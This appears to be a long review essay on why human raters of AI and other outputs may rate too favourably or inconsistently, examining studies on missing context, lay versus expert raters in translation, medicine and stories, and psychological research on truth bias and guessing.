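The experiment is too small to show whether context raises or lowers toxicity ratings. With context, nine comments went from non-toxic to toxic and four went from toxic to non-toxic. The paper reports a significant difference, but if context had no systematic effect, 13 changes would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. The researchers also asked raters whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the one they were judging, to make sure they read it, and this question may have made them look for hostility. A larger comparison also found more toxicity with context, at 1.5% of 10,000 comments versus 0.6% of 10,000 judged alone, but the two sets contained different comments.

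Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found the opposite in a larger and better-controlled experiment. They collected 8,018 reply tweets and had workers from the same pool label them all twice, first with the preceding conversation and about three months later without it. Each label was the majority vote of three workers. The workers marked 1,472 tweets (18%) as abusive without context, but only 800 (10%) with it. In one example, a user jokes about the furious phone call they are about to make, and another replies, with a swear word, that they are hanging up. The reply continues the joke, but looks like a real outburst to someone who hasn't seen the conversation.

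The proportional drop was larger for longer conversations. The share of tweets rated abusive fell from 20% to 12%, or about two-fifths, when there was one earlier message, and from 14% to 6%, or more than half, when there were six or more. We would expect this if the earlier messages were changing raters' minds.

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, also found that context made comments look less toxic. They had new raters judge 10,000 comments with the previous comment visible, after other raters had judged the same comments without it. Each comment's score was the share of its raters who called it toxic. With context, the score fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. They describe this as consistent with their team's earlier Wikipedia result, but in that result context made comments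 look more toxic.

Part of the imbalance probably comes from the number of raters. Each comment had ten raters without context and only five with it, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who objects. If every rater had a 2% chance of calling any comment toxic, with or without context, about 17% of scores would fall and 9% would rise even though context had no effect. Xenos and colleagues report a similar trend when they reduce each score to "toxic" or "not toxic", which should be less sensitive to this problem, but only about 5% of comments changed label. The tweet experiment is stronger evidence because it used the same number of raters in both conditions.

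### Do raters simply judge what they can see?

The tweet ratings are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to judge favourably when information is missing. Raters may instead judge the part they can see as if it were the whole, so that a fluent sentence looks like a good translation and a swear word looks like abuse. Context can then make their judgement more or less favourable, depending on whether the visible part looks worse or better than the whole.

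The two accounts often predict the same result, so only some comparisons can distinguish them. One is the reversal in the second film-chat experiment, where raters who could not see the user's reply found responses less interesting.

| What raters judged without full context | Prediction if raters favour what they cannot judge | Prediction if raters judge what is visible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
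| Single sentences from fluent machine translations | More favourable | More favourable | Machine did better against human translators |
| Whole translations without the source | More favourable | Little change, because most errors are visible | Little change |
| Wikipedia comments, few of them openly hostile | Fewer toxic | Fewer toxic | Fewer toxic |
| Tweets, many of them containing swear words | Fewer abusive | More abusive | More abusive |
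| Plainly worded film suggestions, rated for interest | More favourable | Less favourable | Less favourable |

The tweets are the best test. Besides comparing the totals, Menini and colleagues checked every tweet against a list of profanities. The presence of a listed word had a correlation of 0.77 with the label "abusive" when raters saw the tweet alone, and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. So raters relied much more on the wording when they couldn't see how people were using it.

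The smaller number of abusive labels does not fully explain the correlation's drop to 0.39 in context. A correlation of this kind can fall just because one label becomes rarer, but given the figures for tweets judged alone, it could still have reached at least 0.54. The pattern also counts against the idea that raters without context were just readier to tick "abusive". If they had been, the extra labels should have fallen on polite and profane tweets alike, which would have weakened the link with profanity.

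A general positivity bias could still exist if "not abusive" is not the default in moderation, since raters who cannot tell may flag a post to be safe. But the default would then depend on the task, and the bias could not predict the direction of an error without a separate theory of what raters consider safe. Flagging to be safe also would not explain why the Wikipedia raters flagged fewer comments when they lacked context.

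The visible-part account can explain both results by how hostile the material looked without context. Few of the Wikipedia comments looked hostile on their own, so context was more likely to reveal a hidden insult than to show that an apparent one was harmless. The tweets contained many more apparent insults, some of which turned out to be banter. But this explanation came after the results, and it does not fit the comments studied by Xenos and colleagues well. Nearly all of those looked harmless too, yet context lowered more scores than it raised. The website could also matter, since an outsider is likely to miss different things when Twitter users joke with friends than when Wikipedia editors argue.

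The experiment in which translators judged translations without seeing the source text is weaker evidence against positivity bias than the table suggests. If the translators could find nearly all the errors from the Portuguese alone, they had enough information to judge, and a bias that affects only people who lack that information would not have changed their ratings. The experiment does rule out the broader claim that hiding any part of the material makes raters generous.

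Search ratings are hard to fit into either account. The raters who refused to accept "it" as a reference to goldfish judged what was visible, but the rater who imagined a demanding medical reader added something that wasn't on the screen. Chouldechova and Mease mention earlier research in which raters without specialist knowledge gave too much weight to whether a page prominently displayed the query's words, which is closer to judging by surface features.

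Both accounts may be partly right. Raters might rely on the visible information when it points clearly one way, and be favourable only when it is uninformative. There is little direct evidence for the second part. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) report, but do not test, a reviewer's suggestion that people who rate single words out of context assume the nicest meaning, which could make language in general look more positive than it is.

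An experiment could separate the two accounts by having raters judge answers whose appearance is misleading, both with and without the user's request. Some answers would be well written but wrong for the request, and others would be clumsy or blunt but right. If raters favour whatever they cannot judge, hiding the request should raise the scores of the well-written wrong answers without lowering those of the clumsy right ones. If raters judge what they can see, hiding it should raise the first group's scores and lower the second's. None of the studies above made this comparison. Most answers that developers now need to evaluate are fluent and on topic. Both accounts predict inflated scores for such answers, so ordinary evaluation data will rarely show which account is correct.

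## Do raters who lack the knowledge to judge also rate too high?

A user of HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). A doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Someone without medical training can read the entire question and GPT-3's answer and still have no reason to object. If they rate the answer highly, it can't be because they lacked context.

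### Missed errors and favourable defaults

A rater can overrate a wrong answer because they miss the error and believe the answer is right, or because they realise they can't tell and give it a good rating anyway. The second habit is a favourable default.

Suppose that 50 of 100 medical answers are right and 50 are wrong. One rater accepts all the right answers and also accepts 40 of the wrong ones because he misses their errors. Another cannot assess any of the answers and accepts nine out of ten regardless, which comes to 45 right and 45 wrong. Both accept 90 answers, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by counting the right and wrong answers separately.

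To distinguish positivity bias from an inability to spot errors, an evaluator has to know how raters treated good outputs as well as bad ones. A low error-detection rate is not enough, because raters who overlook critical errors, as some did in the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, may believe that the summaries are sound.

### Lay people and medical answers

The emphysema question comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The researchers classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of its verdicts were "Maybe" or "No", and 44% of the GPT-3 answers fell into this group.

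In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer per question, without knowing who had written it. They marked each answer as valid or not. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their average trustworthiness ratings, on a five-point scale, were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively.

The participants barely distinguished between the answers that the physicians had judged good and those they had judged bad. They may have been accepting nearly everything, like the second rater in the example above, or they may have found no fault with most of the answers because they did not know what a fault would look like. They rejected so few answers of either kind that we cannot tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

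Participants accepted the doctors' answers less often than GPT-3's. If people accepted whatever they could not assess at some fixed rate, the two acceptance rates should have been about the same. Participants also reported understanding the doctors' answers less well (3.97 out of 5, against 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers). Some of the doctors had clearly typed in a hurry. One answer about taping a football player's fingers is full of misspellings, while GPT-3's answer to the same question reads smoothly. Participants may have judged answers correct because they were easy to follow.

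The physicians' labels are also open to question. The four who set them knew that the answers came from an AI. Three of them later rated doctors' answers too, and they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label, and a lay person who accepted one was not necessarily wrong. The category also includes answers that no physician had called inaccurate, because three "Maybe" verdicts and one "Yes" were enough to put an answer there.

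A separate experiment suggests that people can guess without realizing it. Shekar and colleagues asked 98 participants whether each answer came from a doctor or an AI. Participants were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. If people are equally unaware of their limits when they judge medical accuracy, most of the overrating in the main experiment would come from missing errors rather than from rating high by default. This is only a hint, though, because identifying an author is a different task from checking a diagnosis.

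The percentages record how people rated GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Current models make far fewer medical errors. The errors that remain may be harder for a lay person to spot, but we cannot tell from ratings of GPT-3's answers how lay people would rate newer ones.

### Crowdworkers and professional translators

Translation allows a cleaner comparison because amateurs and professionals can rate the same sentences on the same scale. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowdworkers' and professional translators' ratings of ten sets of English-to-German translations, three by people and seven by machines. Both groups scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They could also scroll through the rest of the document, so the crowdworkers had the context whose absence caused trouble in the sentence-by-sentence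 evaluations.

| English-to-German translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the professionals did to all ten translations, and to all ten in a second test, which used Chinese-to-English translations. The worse the professionals thought a German translation was, the more the crowdworkers overrated it. The crowdworkers' averages spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84.

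Another group of professional translators supports the first group's ranking, which counts against the possibility that the first group was simply too strict. The second group marked every error they found as major or minor. By their count, the worst machine translation had the equivalent of one major error in about every three segments, and the best human translation had one in about every 23. The crowdworkers rated the two less than half a point apart.

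This is strong evidence that people without expertise rate translations too high, but it does not show whether they miss errors or rate favourably by default. A crowdworker who misses most errors will overrate bad translations much more than good ones. So will one who gives everything a 5, since that is close to what the best translation deserves and far above what the worst deserves. A third possibility is that crowdworkers notice errors and forgive them. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowdworkers were more accepting of subtle translation errors than professionals were.

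The researchers released the individual ratings, which could narrow this down. A rater who finds nothing wrong with a flawed sentence has good reason to give it a 6, while one who is playing safe might give 4s and 5s to good and bad sentences alike.

The paraphrase in the third row of the table is a partial test of whether crowdworkers favour translations that are hard to check. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, so its sentences did not follow the English closely and were harder to check against it. Crowdworkers ranked the paraphrase below two of the machine translations, whereas the professionals ranked it above all seven. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. Crowdworkers still scored the paraphrase higher than the professionals did, but they were less lenient with it than with the machine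 translations.

### Crowdworkers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, included enough good stories to show how raters score both good and bad ones. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit and paired each with a human story and a story by GPT-2, an early language model that often strayed from the prompt. Crowdworkers and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the human and GPT-2 stories, and the researchers ran the human-story task on three different days. The table gives the first day's results.

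| Quality | Human stories, crowdworkers | Human stories, teachers | GPT-2 stories, crowdworkers | GPT-2 stories, teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 4.11 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.73 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.71 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.42 | 2.96 |

(The paper's discussion makes the crowdworkers look even more generous, because it compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2 with the crowdworkers' scores for the human stories.)

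The crowdworkers rated the relevance of GPT-2's stories 0.9 points higher than the teachers did. But they gave lower ratings than the teachers to the human stories on all four qualities, and to GPT-2's grammar, which the teachers thought excellent. The crowdworkers' averages all fell between 3.37 and 4.11, somewhat above the middle of the scale, whatever they were rating. This resembles a default rating, which would raise a poor system's scores and lower a good one's. Missed errors cannot explain the lower ratings, because a rater who overlooks mistakes has no reason to mark down a well-written story.

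However, the crowdworkers probably didn't lack knowledge, since people can see that a story has strayed from its prompt without being trained as teachers. Many of the workers were rushing. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story of up to 150 words and its four questions. When the researchers removed these people from one day's ratings of human stories, the average coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33, so the hasty raters had apparently been scoring good stories too low.

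The crowdworkers also had nothing to compare the stories with. When Karpinska and colleagues showed a new group of crowdworkers a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they rated the relevance of the GPT-2 stories at 2.70 on average, close to the teachers' 2.54. The teachers also had a basis for comparison, because they had read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's. Of these comparisons with experts, this study has the clearest sign that raters used a default rating, but they probably did so because they made too little effort and had no standard to judge by. They may have been able to judge the stories.

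Expertise seems to matter less when raters judge ordinary conversation. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) had four groups of people with different backgrounds evaluate four chatbots. Scores on a rating scale differed only slightly between groups, although some differences appeared between people with more and less experience of chatbots. Results varied more between groups when raters chose the better of two chatbots. Most people can tell whether a chat is going well, so these raters may have had most of the knowledge they needed and little reason to fall back on a default rating.

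### Confident wording and factual errors

Checking facts takes more effort than judging a chat, so raters may look for a shortcut. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspected that raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if they did not know the subject. Crowdworkers then marked whether each text contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.

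The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors and too few cases where a text misrepresented its source material. The shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false.

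On this kind of form, raters answer whether the text contains a factual error, so a rater who checked but missed an error gives the same answer as one who did not know and left it at "no". The effect of tone does rule out the possibility that raters answered "no" at a constant rate whenever they were unsure. If they had, it would not have mattered how confident the text sounded.

In another part of the study, unsure raters judged accuracy too harshly. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. These texts should have been as accurate as the rest, and the researchers told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them as containing more factual errors. The researchers think that raters form a general impression of a text, which then influences their answers to specific questions.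 If so, a rater who cannot check a fact would judge it more or less generously depending on the impression the text makes. The raters in the context experiments similarly seem to have judged whatever they could see.

The evidence is weaker because the "experts" were the researchers, who knew what they expected to find. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. The dependence on tone is more likely than the error rates to hold for newer models, because it concerns the readers.

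If lay raters rely on wording, automated judges that rely on it too should agree with them more than with experts. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, compared 11 language models with human raters on 20 datasets and found that, on graded scales, every model's scores were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. They suggest a shared reliance on surface features as one explanation, but call it speculative. The experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the experts may have had harder material.

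### When less knowledge means lower or noisier ratings

Search evaluation gives the least support to the idea that raters who lack knowledge rate too high. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008) compared specialists with general raters on search queries about programming and biomedicine. The general raters gave "shallow, inaccurate ratings" and disagreed more often about what the queries meant. Many appeared to give up and look for the query's words on the page.

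Raters who judge pages by matching keywords can rate them too high or too low. For the invented query "segfault when freeing pointer twice", a rater who does not program may approve a page that repeats those words without explaining anything, and reject one that explains the problem under its usual name, "double free". Whether the average rating rises or falls depends on how many pages of each kind the search engine returns. A lack of knowledge could therefore make individual ratings useless without changing the average.

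*The role of domain knowledge in document selection*, a laboratory study, followed 35 people as they searched for information about genomics. Those who knew less about the field read fewer documents and rated them as less relevant than those who knew more. This is the reverse of positivity bias, but the two groups had chosen different documents to read. The less knowledgeable tended to open whatever was near the top of the list, and the more knowledgeable may have given higher ratings because they had picked better documents.

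Unlike paid raters, people who search for their own purposes also have a reason to be strict. A document they can't understand is of little use to them, even if it would answer an expert's question perfectly.

### Supervisors who doubt their own competence

*Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* (Gomes, Driman and colleagues, 2021) describes an "incompetence bias", in which raters who doubt their own ability to judge a task give high marks because they do not want to penalise someone else for the raters' own shortcomings. This bias requires raters to know that they cannot judge, whereas they can miss an error without knowing it.

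Gomes and colleagues tested a form for assessing how trainee pathologists examine tissue during surgery. Twenty-three supervisors filled in 90 forms, scoring eight aspects of the work from 1 to 5. They often left the scores for case preparation and efficiency blank. In group interviews, the researchers learned that supervisors could not always assess these two aspects and sometimes gave high marks so as not to be unfair. One trainee said that supervisors often did not check the preparation themselves.

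The scores are compatible with this. Supervisors said they were really assessing the diagnosis, and diagnosis had the lowest average of the eight, at 4.41. Preparation averaged 4.75 and efficiency 4.84. But communication, which supervisors could presumably judge well, had the highest average, at 4.89. Nobody with better information rated the same trainees, so it is impossible to tell which high marks were undeserved.

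The supervisors also had other reasons to rate kindly, with some admitting that they were lenient in general or favoured trainees they knew well. In the interviews, they all agreed that trainees are not ready to do this work alone before their fourth or fifth year, yet on the forms they marked second- and third-year trainees as ready in 35 out of 52 cases. This may be partly because they usually assessed the first case of the day, which tended to be easy. Even so, they had a clear view of what trainees could do, and their ratings were more favourable than that view.

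High marks are therefore poor evidence that a rater lacked knowledge. In *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017) studied estate agents in Hong Kong who rated colleagues they had seen at work, and found that the more generous raters tended to be more extroverted and agreeable. A crowdworker who rates a chatbot has no colleague to protect or working relationship to preserve. Incompetence bias, as Gomes and colleagues define it, depends on sparing a person, so it may carry over only weakly to AI output.

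### Ratings of a lecturer who did not exist

The surest way to tell whether raters score high by default or because they miss errors is to have them rate something that has no errors to miss. *A curious case of the phantom professor* (Uijtdehaage and O'Neal, 2015) came very close to doing this. At the end of two courses, medical students had to evaluate all their lecturers on a five-point scale. Each list included an invented lecturer with a name such as "Pat Turner" and a bland lecture title. Students could choose "Not Applicable" for any lecturer they preferred not to rate.

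Of 277 students, 183 (66%) rated the invented lecturer. The next year, the researchers added a photograph of a model who did not look like anyone on the staff, and 140 of 285 students (49%) still gave a rating. A cannot-tell option evidently does not stop people from judging what they know nothing about, at least when they also have to work through a list of 23 to 52 real lecturers.

This shows that students were willing to rate without any basis, but not that they rated favourably. The published results report how many students rated the invented lecturers, but not the scores they gave. Those scores would be the most direct measure in this research of how people rate by default, especially if compared with the scores for the real lecturers on the same form. The written comments were mixed. One student praised the "great context" the lecturer had provided, and another complained that the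 lectures "moved too fast".

An older case suggests that such ratings are not always equally favourable. Uijtdehaage and O'Neal describe a 1977 paper in which Reynolds reported that psychology students had evaluated a film about sexuality and a lecture on the history of psychology, both of which had been cancelled. The great majority rated the film higher, presumably because it sounded more interesting.

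## Why would someone who cannot tell lean towards a good rating?

Some people will rate a lecturer who does not exist, but their willingness to rate does not explain why they would give a good rating rather than a bad one. Psychologists and survey researchers have proposed several reasons, including a habit of agreeing and a sensible guess that most things are fine. Most of their evidence comes from exams, opinion surveys and experiments in which people judge whether a speaker is lying. Applying it to people who rate AI output is an inference, because the researchers who studied film chats, translations and medical answers did not try to separate these causes.

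### Guessing "true" and saying yes

In the 1940s, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach found that students who did not know an answer on a true-false test guessed "true" more often than "false". A student who knows nothing and guesses "true" 60% of the time will get 60% of the true statements right but only 40% of the false ones, so the false statements are a better test of knowledge. A rater with the same habit would look more competent on a batch of mostly correct answers than on a batch of mostly wrong ones.

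One possible cause is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Researchers can test for it by rewriting statements to mean the opposite, as the psychologist Douglas Jackson did with a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. People who agreed more with the original statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones, although consistent views would have led them to agree less with the reversed ones.

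If acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, explains positivity bias, raters who cannot judge an output should say yes both to "Is this response relevant?" and to "Is this response irrelevant?" In the first film-chat experiment, "relevant" was the favourable answer, so acquiescence and leniency would have produced the same ratings. But when Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers about errors, "yes" was the unfavourable answer, and the crowdworkers gave it too rarely. Acquiescence cannot explain that result, though laziness might, if leaving an error unmarked took less work than marking it.

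In 1991, the survey researcher Jon Krosnick explained careless survey answers mainly as a way of saving effort. He argued that people often "satisfice", or settle for an answer that is good enough, especially when a question is hard or they have little motivation. In a mild case, a respondent looks for reasons to agree and stops after finding one. In a severe case, the respondent skips the thinking and picks whatever seems easy to defend, which often means agreeing. A rater might likewise notice that a chatbot has named a real film, take that as a reason to mark the message relevant, and stop checking.

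If raters lean towards good ratings to save effort, then more time, better pay or an easier task should weaken the lean. But saving effort does not always raise scores. The crowdworkers who hastily rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues seem to have scored good stories too low, perhaps because the easy answer on a five-point scale is near the middle.

People also lean towards "true" when agreeing with the question would push them towards "lie". In *Uncertain veracity judgments* (Zloteanu, 2023), 210 people watched 20 videos of speakers describing a holiday, half of whom were lying. Participants gave a percentage for how likely it was that each speaker was lying, or how sure they were of it. The average was about 42%, although a habit of agreeing with the question should have produced high percentages. When Zloteanu counted anything below 50% as a "truth" verdict, participants gave about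 four more "truth" than "lie" verdicts per 20 videos. They could have entered 50% whenever they had no idea, so being forced to choose between two answers is not the only source of the lean either.

### Does understanding begin with belief?

Psychologists call this lean the truth bias and have two main competing explanations for it. On the Spinozan view, people cannot understand a statement without first believing it, and rejecting it afterwards takes effort. On the Cartesian view, people can understand a statement and remain undecided, though they may still favour "true" when they have to choose.

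If people believe claims automatically, raters who are tired or distracted will accept false ones without feeling any doubt they could report on a rating form. If people are instead undecided and guess "true" only under pressure, a form that lets them say they are undecided should remove much of the bias.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone published the best-known evidence for the Spinozan view in 1990. They showed people definitions of invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and followed many of them with a word that marked the definition as true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded just after this word, and participants had to press a button. In a later test, this distraction made people more likely to misremember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. We would expect this result if belief is automatic and only disbelief takes effort.

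The same pattern can come from guessing, however. Let m be the share of labels that a person remembers, and g the share of forgotten labels for which they guess "true". Then

correct answers for true statements = m + (1 − m) × g

correct answers for false statements = m + (1 − m) × (1 − g)

Suppose that people guess "true" for three-quarters of the labels they have forgotten, and that distraction cuts the share they remember from 90% to 60% for true and false statements alike. Their score falls from 97.5% to 90% on true statements and from 92.5% to 70% on false ones. Distraction harmed memory for both equally, but the score on true statements fell less because most of the guesses about them were correct.

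The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes two experiments in which Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder used a more detailed model of this kind to separate memory from guessing. With trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels. With invented words, the raw scores reproduced the Spinozan pattern, but in the model this pattern was due to guessing. Distracted people guessed "true" more often, and distraction impaired their memory only for the "true" labels.

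In the trivia experiment, those guesses were more often "false" than "true". Participants could answer that a statement's label had been "true", "false" or "uncertain". By the model's estimate, undistracted people who had forgotten a label guessed "true" 13% of the time and "false" 21% of the time. Distraction raised these figures to 23% and 28%. Most of the other guesses were "uncertain", which may have seemed the natural choice to someone who could not remember.

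Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested the Spinozan view again with 208 people and advertisements for fictitious brands. Each claim had a "true" badge, a "false" badge, or no badge. If people store everything as true unless they learn otherwise, a "true" badge adds nothing to remember, so they should later confuse claims that had one with claims that had no badge. Participants remembered both kinds of badge equally well, whether most claims they saw were true or most were false.

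Automatic belief would explain only some ratings. A lay rater might believe the claims in a medical answer on reading them. But a recommendation such as "You should watch *Super*" makes no claim about the user's request, so a rater could believe it and still have no opinion about its relevance.

### What changes when people can answer "unsure"

Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, tested the two views by giving some participants a third answer. They showed 81 people silent eight-second clips of speakers talking about a holiday. The word "Lie" or "Truth" appeared after each clip, and on some trials a tone interrupted participants while they were taking in the word. Participants later saw a still picture of each speaker and had to recall which word had followed the clip. About half could answer only "lie" or "truth", and the rest could also answer "unsure".

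In another experiment, reported in *Are You Hiding Something From Me?*, Street and Richardson (2014) asked 79 students to watch complete video statements with sound and then judge them. Nobody gave these students the answer or interrupted them. Again, about half had an "unsure" option. In both experiments, half of the speakers were lying, and the researchers dropped the "unsure" answers before comparing the groups.

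| Task | "Truth" answers, forced choice | "Truth" answers, "unsure" available |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a label after an interruption | 56% | 51% |
| Recall a label without an interruption | 47% | 48% |
| Judge a complete statement | 54% | 61% |

The results for recalling labels fit the Cartesian view. When people had to choose between "truth" and "lie", interruption raised the share of "truth" answers by nine percentage points. When they could also say they were unsure, the increase was only three points, which could easily be chance. About 10% of answers were "unsure", and they replaced "truth" answers, not "lie" answers. Apparently, people who had missed the label guessed "truth" when they had to choose.

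With complete statements, adding an "unsure" option had the opposite effect to the one Street and Richardson predicted. "Truth" answers went from 54% of all answers to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance, while "lie" answers fell from 46% to 33%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the "unsure" answers replaced "lie" answers. Once the researchers discarded the "unsure" answers, "truth" made up a larger share of the remaining answers than it had without the option.

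*Lie Detection* (Street, 2013), a doctoral thesis that includes the second of these experiments, attributes the difference to two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who has missed the relevant information has to rely on general experience, which suggests that people usually tell the truth. But if someone has heard everything and still cannot decide, they may treat that difficulty as a warning sign and answer "lie".

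The same distinction could apply to raters, making positivity bias more likely when context is missing than when a rater has read everything and is still confused. A rater who cannot see the user's request may assume that the response suits it, while one who has read a whole medical answer and cannot follow it may mark it down. The second case would fit the lay readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues, who judged the doctors' less readable answers more harshly.

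But Street arrived at this explanation only after seeing the results, and some of the published support for it looks doubtful. Street and Richardson report that participants were unsure about 39% of the lies and 26% of the true statements, which would show that feeling unsure is a useful clue to lying. Half the statements were lies, so these figures imply that 32.5% of all answers were "unsure", but Street and Richardson report only 17%. The 39% and 26% may be mislabelled shares of "lie" answers, which made up 33% of all answers.

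Street's other experiments give mixed support to the idea that forced choice produces the lean. In one, 45 people held down a key to show what they believed at each moment while a speaker talked. Those who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" leaned towards "truth" throughout. Those who also had an "unsure" key leaned less towards "truth". They used the "unsure" key for more than a third of the opening part of a statement, but this fell to 17% by the end. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, conclude from this kind of evidence that people do not automatically accept what they hear. The "unsure" option fairly clearly reduced the bias but may not have removed it, because the second group's data fitted "no lean" only 1.6 times better than "some lean".

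In another experiment, Street repeated the invented-word task with an "unsure" option. When participants who had this option did choose between "true" and "false", they still chose "true" roughly 60% to 70% of the time, whether or not a tone had interrupted them. So some people lean towards "true" even when they can decline to judge, and even in a task much like the one in which Street and Kingstone eliminated the effect of distraction.

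### When "good" is the best guess

A favourable guess may also be sensible. Suppose that 80 of a chatbot's 100 responses are good, but the rater cannot tell which ones. Marking every response "good" would produce 80 correct labels, whereas tossing a coin for each would produce about 50. Marking 80 responses at random "good" and the rest "bad" would produce 68 on average, because 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones would be labelled correctly.

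Suppose 80% of a chatbot's responses are good, but a rater cannot tell which ones. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should mark every response good, and the same holds whenever more than half of the responses are good. This gives the evaluator a poor result, because the labels put the chatbot's score at 100% instead of 80% and do not identify any of the bad responses.

This account makes a prediction that distinguishes it from automatic belief and from a general habit of agreeing. If raters know that most outputs are bad, they should guess "bad". Street and Richardson, in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, tested the equivalent for lies. They told participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful, although half were truthful in every group. Street's thesis gives the results for 83 participants:

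| Share of speakers participants expected to be truthful | "Truth" answers while watching | "Truth" answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 48% |
| 50% | 53% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 72% |

Expectations clearly affected the answers. People who expected mostly lies leaned towards "lie" even while they watched, which is hard to reconcile with automatic belief. But in their final verdicts, they still called almost half of the speakers truthful. Participants could barely tell lies from truths, so someone who believed that four in five speakers were lying should have answered "lie" nearly every time.

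Street suggests that a lifetime of mostly honest conversation may have outweighed the experimenter's figure as the statement went on, or that the speakers may simply have been persuasive. Street also acknowledges that participants may have adjusted their answers because they could see what the researchers were testing. Still, expectations seem to matter in the same way outside the laboratory. Street and Kingstone cite research in which police officers tended to judge suspects' statements to be lies, and attribute this to the officers' belief that suspects usually lie.

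Raters who cannot tell whether an AI's output is good might assume that a company would not deploy a useless chatbot, or judge by the products they use at home. Few rating tasks include feedback that would correct a wrong assumption, so raters could go on guessing "good" long after a system had begun to fail. An evaluator could test this explanation by showing raters the correct verdicts on a series of bad responses, then asking them to rate more responses without the context. If their ratings became harsher, that would suggest they were guessing from experience rather than merely being agreeable.

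### Not noticing that something is missing

Raters may not know they are guessing, because they think they have all the information they need. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) called this the illusion of information adequacy. They asked people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. Some people read arguments for both options, while others read arguments for only one. Those who read one side felt about as well informed as those who read both, and they tended to recommend the option their arguments supported.

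People in that experiment followed the arguments available to them and were not more favourable in general. Similarly, raters who judge only what they can see may be too kind to a fluent answer and too harsh on a joke that contains a swear word. Failing to notice that information is missing therefore explains why raters give a verdict without hesitating, but whether that verdict is favourable depends on what they can see. When they see a film suggestion without the request, they will usually lean towards a good rating.

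Confidence is a poor guide to whether people are guessing. In Zloteanu's study, participants were right about 50% of the time, as they would be by chance, but rated their confidence at about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Street found almost no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy.

If raters overrate outputs because they do not notice that they lack information, telling them that earlier messages are missing should lower their confidence and change some of their ratings. It should have little effect on raters who already know they are guessing.

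### The cost of a harsh label

Even a rater who suspects that an output is bad may prefer not to say so. A low rating can need more explanation than a high one. On crowdwork sites, a client who dislikes a worker's answers can also refuse to pay for them, and a refusal lowers the approval record that clients use to decide whom to hire. Siro and colleagues, for example, chose workers by their past record and rejected some of the completed tasks.

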